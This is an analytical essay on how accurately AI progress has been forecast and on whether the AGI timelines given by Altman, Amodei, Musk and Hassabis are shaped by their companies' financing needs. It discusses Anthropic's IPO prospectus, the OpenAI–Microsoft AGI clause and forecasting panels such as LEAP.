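*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as they had described, so it was taking about one and a half times as long. A note added later raised the figure to about 75%, or one and a third times as long. The result also depends on the averaging method. The 65% figure came from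 averaging within categories of prediction first. Before the update, treating every prediction separately gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

### Most other forecasters were too slow

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd wrote that someone who expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Nearly everyone else underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was.

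These are some of the forecasts he checked, with the forecaster in brackets:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
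| AI solves something like a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath problems have answers that software can check, so a model gets no credit for a plausible argument alone. METR's time horizon, its measure of task length, depends heavily on the reliability required. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% reliability and just over three hours at 80%. The revenue figures are annualized, which means they extend the current rate of sales over a year, so $100 billion in July doesn't mean the companies had already collected that much.

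The Millennium Prize forecast is the largest error on the list. The researchers allowed about 30 years for something that took 21 months. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it. Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes, and they probably apply to others. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score that climbs from 2% to 4% is doubling, five more steps would take it past the maximum of 100%. Adding two points each time, as people naturally expect, would take it only to 14%.

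The pattern predates these 18 months. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated how well language models would do on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY. The superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

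Some forecasts were accurate. In a survey about 2025 reported by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right and higher than the score Todd expected a year later. The same respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, so they still tended to underestimate progress. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

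Todd's comparison also covers a period of unusually fast AI progress. People who forecast the fastest progress will look best in such a period, whether or not they know more than other forecasters.

### Applying the rule to the newest dates

Todd's rule of thumb implies that forecasts take between one and three times as long as predicted to come true. In August 2026, Altman forecast an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, a little over four months away. Three times that is nearly 13 months, so the rule gives a range from the end of 2026 to about September 2027.

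Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. Under the rule, it would arrive between late 2028, if his shorter figure is right, and late 2035, if his longer one triples to nine years. This widens his one-year range to seven years.

It is doubtful that the rule should stretch this far, because six months becoming six to 18 can mean two things. The wait may be up to three times as long, or it may be up to a year longer. For a forecast of six months these are identical, but for a longer one they come apart:

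| Forecast | Date as stated | Wait up to three times as long | Wait up to a year longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: an internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | End of 2026 to September 2027 | End of 2026 to end of 2027 |
| Hassabis: AI with all the brain's cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Late 2028 to late 2035 | Late 2028 to late 2030 |

The better version depends on why forecasts slip. If the technology arrives on time and people then need some months to fix its faults and get used to it, adding a fixed delay makes sense. If leaders consistently underestimate how much work remains, the error should grow with the length of the forecast. In the three forecasts from 2025, Amodei was 8 to 13 months late on a six-month forecast, Altman was at most three months late on a twelve-month forecast, and Musk is at least 11 months late on a 21-month forecast. The delay hasn't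 grown steadily with the length of the forecast, but three cases, one of them still unresolved, are far too few to settle the question.

Long forecasts can also go wrong because what AI will do in three years may depend on something nobody has invented yet, such as a way for models to keep learning. What it will do in six months depends mostly on models that a company is already training, and its chief executive has often seen them. Experience with short forecasts is therefore little help in predicting how long an invention will take. Hinton's five-year forecast about radiologists is now ten years old, and hospitals still need them. Musk said in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans within five years, and more than six have passed.

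Long forecasts could equally turn out to be too late. The researchers who expected to wait about 30 years for a solution to a Millennium Prize problem were also making a long forecast, and AI has sped up research since most of these predictions were made. So the rule is a sensible correction to Altman's date but not much better than a guess for Hassabis's.

### Where independent forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are now as ambitious as those of the boldest company leaders. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than the top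 experts at virtually everything and able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the research much.

The group had been moving toward earlier dates all year. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, made only slight changes. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

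The jump in November came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic, which implied that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model.

They then tried several simpler calculations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work Claude does gave late 2027. Extending what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. These methods draw on much of the same evidence from one company, so their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would. The group hadn't worked out why its model had been so wrong, and warned that it had published in a hurry.

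A far larger panel gives much later dates for AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts, together with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AGI here means a system on sale to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times what a person would.

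The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If the panel does agree, the experts' median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100. With that chance included, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and about 20% by 2039.

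Part of the gap between LEAP and the company leaders comes from this definition. A single occupation in which AI still trailed the best professionals, say family mediation, would delay the date. Altman's definition has no such requirement, and Amodei's allows for weakness in a few fields. But a stricter definition is unlikely to account for a difference of more than twenty years.

LEAP's short-term forecasts also suggest that its long-term ones are too late. The panel predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach between three and three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. If it reaches six hours at the end of 2026, as Todd thinks likely, it will have doubled in about eight months, and at that pace it would pass eight hours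 in the spring of 2027. LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%, and AI helped solve one ten months later.

The panelists are changing their minds, and the superforecasters are doing so faster than the experts. In the summer of 2025, superforecasters most often expected that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Nine months later, their most common answer was a "technology of the century", such as electricity. All of these answers predate the mathematical results of September 2026 and METR's study of Anthropic.

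Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, uses yet another threshold. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* points readers to the Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A system like the one Altman expects by the end of 2026 would therefore not count if OpenAI kept it secret. The question also requires some physical skills, including assembling a model car, so a system could meet Hassabis's definition and still not qualify.

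The latest large survey of AI researchers is from December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so it is better evidence of what researchers believed two years ago than of when AGI will arrive.

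## Whether business interests bend the forecasts

All four leaders gain when people believe that AI will soon surpass humans. Investors pay more for a company that seems close to building such a system, talented engineers want to work there, and politicians listen to people whose product might change the world before the next election. A chief executive can encourage this belief without lying. For example, one who thinks AGI could arrive at any time between 2027 and 2033 can mention 2027 more often.

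In March 2025, Barfield reported that many researchers saw the forecasts as marketing. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought their warnings served the same purpose, because a company that says its technology is too dangerous for others to operate makes everyone else dependent on it. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

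Kersting's charge is hard to refute because it treats both optimism and alarm as sales talk. In September 2026, the blogger John Gruber made a narrower charge in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026). He argued that Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, made sense only to someone who believed the company was about to win a race to superintelligence. If he is right, the forecast is a large part of what investors are buying. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, a forecast that raised the share price by 1% would have added $15 billion to the company's value.

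The best evidence that business interests bend the forecasts may be a March 2025 web post by Anthropic. The company replaced Amodei's "could" with "we expect" while it was asking the government for a huge expansion of the electricity supply.

### What each company needs from investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus (S-1) on 1 June 2026 and published the full document on 26 October. The offering raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares on offer, so nearly all the money went to the company, according to its pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

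虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the S-1, puts Anthropic's spending commitments for computing at over $530 billion in the next eight to ten years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in all and gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, eight years of revenue would total about $540 billion, and even the smaller spending figure would take nearly all of it.

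Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, but that doesn't mean it needs powerful AI by 2027. Its second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, and a company growing that fast could double or triple its sales with much less powerful AI. Its finances are also healthier than Gruber thought. He wrote that Anthropic wouldn't claim in writing to be profitable, but the S-1 showed an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter. Most of the $42 billion loss he cited for 2025 came from revaluing convertible notes and similar investments as the company's value rose, which didn't use any cash.

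OpenAI announced its own confidential S-1 a week after Anthropic's. It had not set a date and wrote that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier as a private company, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. By late October, Parekh expected the listing in 2027 (*Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, 2026). Fortune reported that Altman had put his excitement about running a public company at "0%". But OpenAI would still need investors' money if it stayed private, since it was still losing money in June because of the cost of its expansion, according to Fortune (2026).

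Musk's AI company, xAI, belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June, so investors can buy into xAI only through SpaceX shares, which also include the rocket business. Musk's prediction that space will soon be the cheapest place to run AI serves both businesses, since data centers in orbit would need many rocket launches.

Hassabis has the least need to impress outside investors because Google can fund DeepMind from the profits of its large existing business. However, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Hassabis has also been the most cautious of the four about AGI, as we would expect if business interests bent the forecasts, but his strict definition of AGI would explain his caution equally well.

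### What Anthropic told investors about future models

A company writes a prospectus to persuade people to buy its shares, but US law lets investors sue if the prospectus misleads them about something important. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of.

Anthropic changed one of these warnings twice in the weeks before the sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions:

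- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened in the past. It added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress.
- On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the doubling in current models.

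The policy defines doubling as making two years' progress, at the baseline pace, in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A day earlier, it had released documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

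IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the second version, notes that a skeptic could read the warning as promotion. It does flatter the company, since investors who hear that models may improve faster than their safeguards will also hear that the research is going very well. But five days before the final version, METR had published its own estimate of roughly a doubling, so Anthropic hadn't invented the acceleration to sell shares. The forecast is weaker, because Anthropic has withheld its predictions for future models.

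Mowshowitz sees self-improving AI as central to Anthropic's business plan as well as one of the risks. In his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop" and have AI improve AI. Anyone who bought shares on that basis was betting on something close to Amodei's forecast.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI once had a more direct financial interest in what counted as AGI. Its contract gave Microsoft, its biggest early backer, rights only to the technology it developed before reaching AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. The board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models by declaring AGI. The Information reported in late 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as systems able to earn OpenAI's early investors about $100 billion in profit.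 Even a model that outperformed every scientist could have failed that test if it was too expensive to run.

The companies revised the contract in October 2025. OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to confirm it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. But it would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue once the panel confirmed AGI.

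A second revision, in 2026, removed that trigger too. OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so Brockman could tell journalists in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

The original clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object. It can't explain Altman's forecast for the end of 2026, which he made after the companies had dropped the clause. But dropping it also made the term less risky for OpenAI to use, because under the old contract a careless claim to have reached AGI could have started a dispute worth billions with its most important partner. By the time OpenAI launched Astra, Siegler saw no downside left in using AGI as a marketing term.

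### Warnings that invite regulation

The leaders' defenders can point out that early dates also carry business risks, because governments have good reason to regulate AI if it will soon outthink everyone. The leaders have often asked for such regulation. Companies preparing to sell shares don't usually propose limits on their main product, but three days after submitting its draft S-1, Anthropic published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industrywide pause.

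Critics call this "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), because saying a product is dangerous enough to need restraining implies that it is very powerful. Making the proposal also required little sacrifice, since it depended on other companies around the world agreeing and on someone enforcing the deal.

Business interests explain some of the warnings better than others. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* joked about how the company's lawyers would word that risk for investors. The State of AI, a news site, argues that no bank selling shares wants such headlines just before an offering, so Anthropic is unlikely to have planned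 them.

Anthropic's prospectus also counts against the marketing theory. The company warned in it of "existential risk to humanity", and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) highlighted the length of the risk section. But Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If fear sold shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize the danger there. Its business interests seem to have made it sound more like a normal company.

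### Forecasts without a company to fund

Musk made his failed five-year forecast in July 2020, about three years before he founded xAI, so his optimism probably came partly from temperament. But he already had some business interest in optimism about AI, because Tesla was selling driver-assistance software on the promise that its cars would one day drive themselves.

Forecasting AGI was a poor way to attract money when Shane Legg made his estimate of about 2030. Amodei's belief in scaling also predates Anthropic, though his 2017 document about it is evidence of his reasoning, not of a forecast date.

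Forecasters outside the AI companies only partly support the leaders' short timelines. The AI Futures Project, which sells no models, gives dates as early as those of the boldest leaders, but it relies heavily on evidence from Anthropic. Most experts in the largest panel expect AGI decades later.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI risk at Cambridge University, offered Barfield another explanation for the gap between companies' and academics' forecasts. People who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. This explanation does not require the leaders to be dishonest, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence, because if only people who expected AGI soon would start such a company, the short timelines of four founders are not four independent pieces of evidence.

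The same filter applies to skeptics, since a researcher who thinks language models are a dead end will probably work on something else. Some skeptics also have business interests. Yann LeCun's company, for example, benefits if investors believe that today's language models won't lead to human-level AI.

### The retreat on job losses

Altman and Amodei both softened their predictions about AI's effect on jobs just before their companies filed to go public. In a May 2026 interview, Altman told the head of an Australian bank that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and was "delighted to be wrong about this" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 six days later, and OpenAI announced its own the week after that.

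Altman's retreat from his warning about job losses can't alone show whether money influenced him. The timing looks suspicious, because voters who expect to lose their jobs are likely to demand regulation. But an honest forecaster would have revised the warning too, because researchers at the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant shift in the mix of occupations, or in how long people stayed unemployed, in the jobs most exposed to AI. Altman also hedged by saying that the risk "still may" materialize.

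Amodei's change was less of a retreat than it sounds. He had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which Rogelberg shortens to half of white-collar jobs. In May he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% full time and become about ten times as productive. This keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much of the work. If ten translators each became ten times as productive and demand for translation tripled, three of them could do all the work and the other seven would have to find other jobs.

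Neither leader gave up his forecast of what AI will be able to do. In June, Amodei repeated his estimate that powerful AI was one to two years away, and that August Altman moved his date for AGI earlier. Slow adoption could protect jobs for a while, but beyond that Amodei's reassurance is hard to reconcile with his own timeline. Once powerful AI exists, humans would keep their 10% of a purely mental job only until employers adopted the technology.

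### Telling bias from honest belief

If the need for money drove these forecasts, the dates should have moved earlier around the share offerings. This is how each leader's forecast changed during 2026, except that Altman's earlier date for AGI is from January 2025:

| Leader | Company's financing | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Draft S-1 in June, share sale in November | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | About five months later |
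| Altman | Draft S-1 in June, listing expected in 2027 | By January 2029 | End of 2026 | Up to two years earlier |
| Musk (all humans combined) | Share sale in June | 2030 or 2031 | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | About the same |
| Hassabis | No offering of DeepMind's own | 2029 to 2031 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Over a year earlier |

Only Altman fits the prediction. The two leaders whose companies sold shares to the public in 2026 did not bring their dates forward, while Hassabis, who had the least reason to please investors, did. This counts against a simple link between fundraising and early dates, but four cases are too few to rule one out. US securities law also discourages executives from promoting a company while it prepares to sell shares. Anthropic published its June announcement (Anthropic, 2026) under a rule that allows little more than the basic facts of an offering. Legal advice may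 therefore explain some of the restraint.

Private forecasts would be much better evidence. If Amodei's internal plans assumed powerful AI in 2030 while he told the public 2027, that would be strong evidence of bias. METR has seen one comparison between public and private claims, in two versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and thought the public version understated how much AI had sped up research, which is the opposite of hype. But Anthropic had a reason to report a speedup below a factor of two, the threshold in its safety policy.

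How much the leaders risk on their forecasts can also indicate how strongly they believe them. Amodei attributes his cautious spending on computing power to slow adoption, but someone less sure of the date would also spend cautiously. Musk could have accepted Marcus's million-dollar bet, but he is so wealthy that doing so would have shown little about what he believes.

Anthropic's employees and early investors will soon be free to sell their shares, and their sales will be a better test. Some will sell just to buy a house or spread their risk. But if the people who have seen the internal models sell most of their shares while the company says powerful AI is a year away, outsiders should trust the forecast less.
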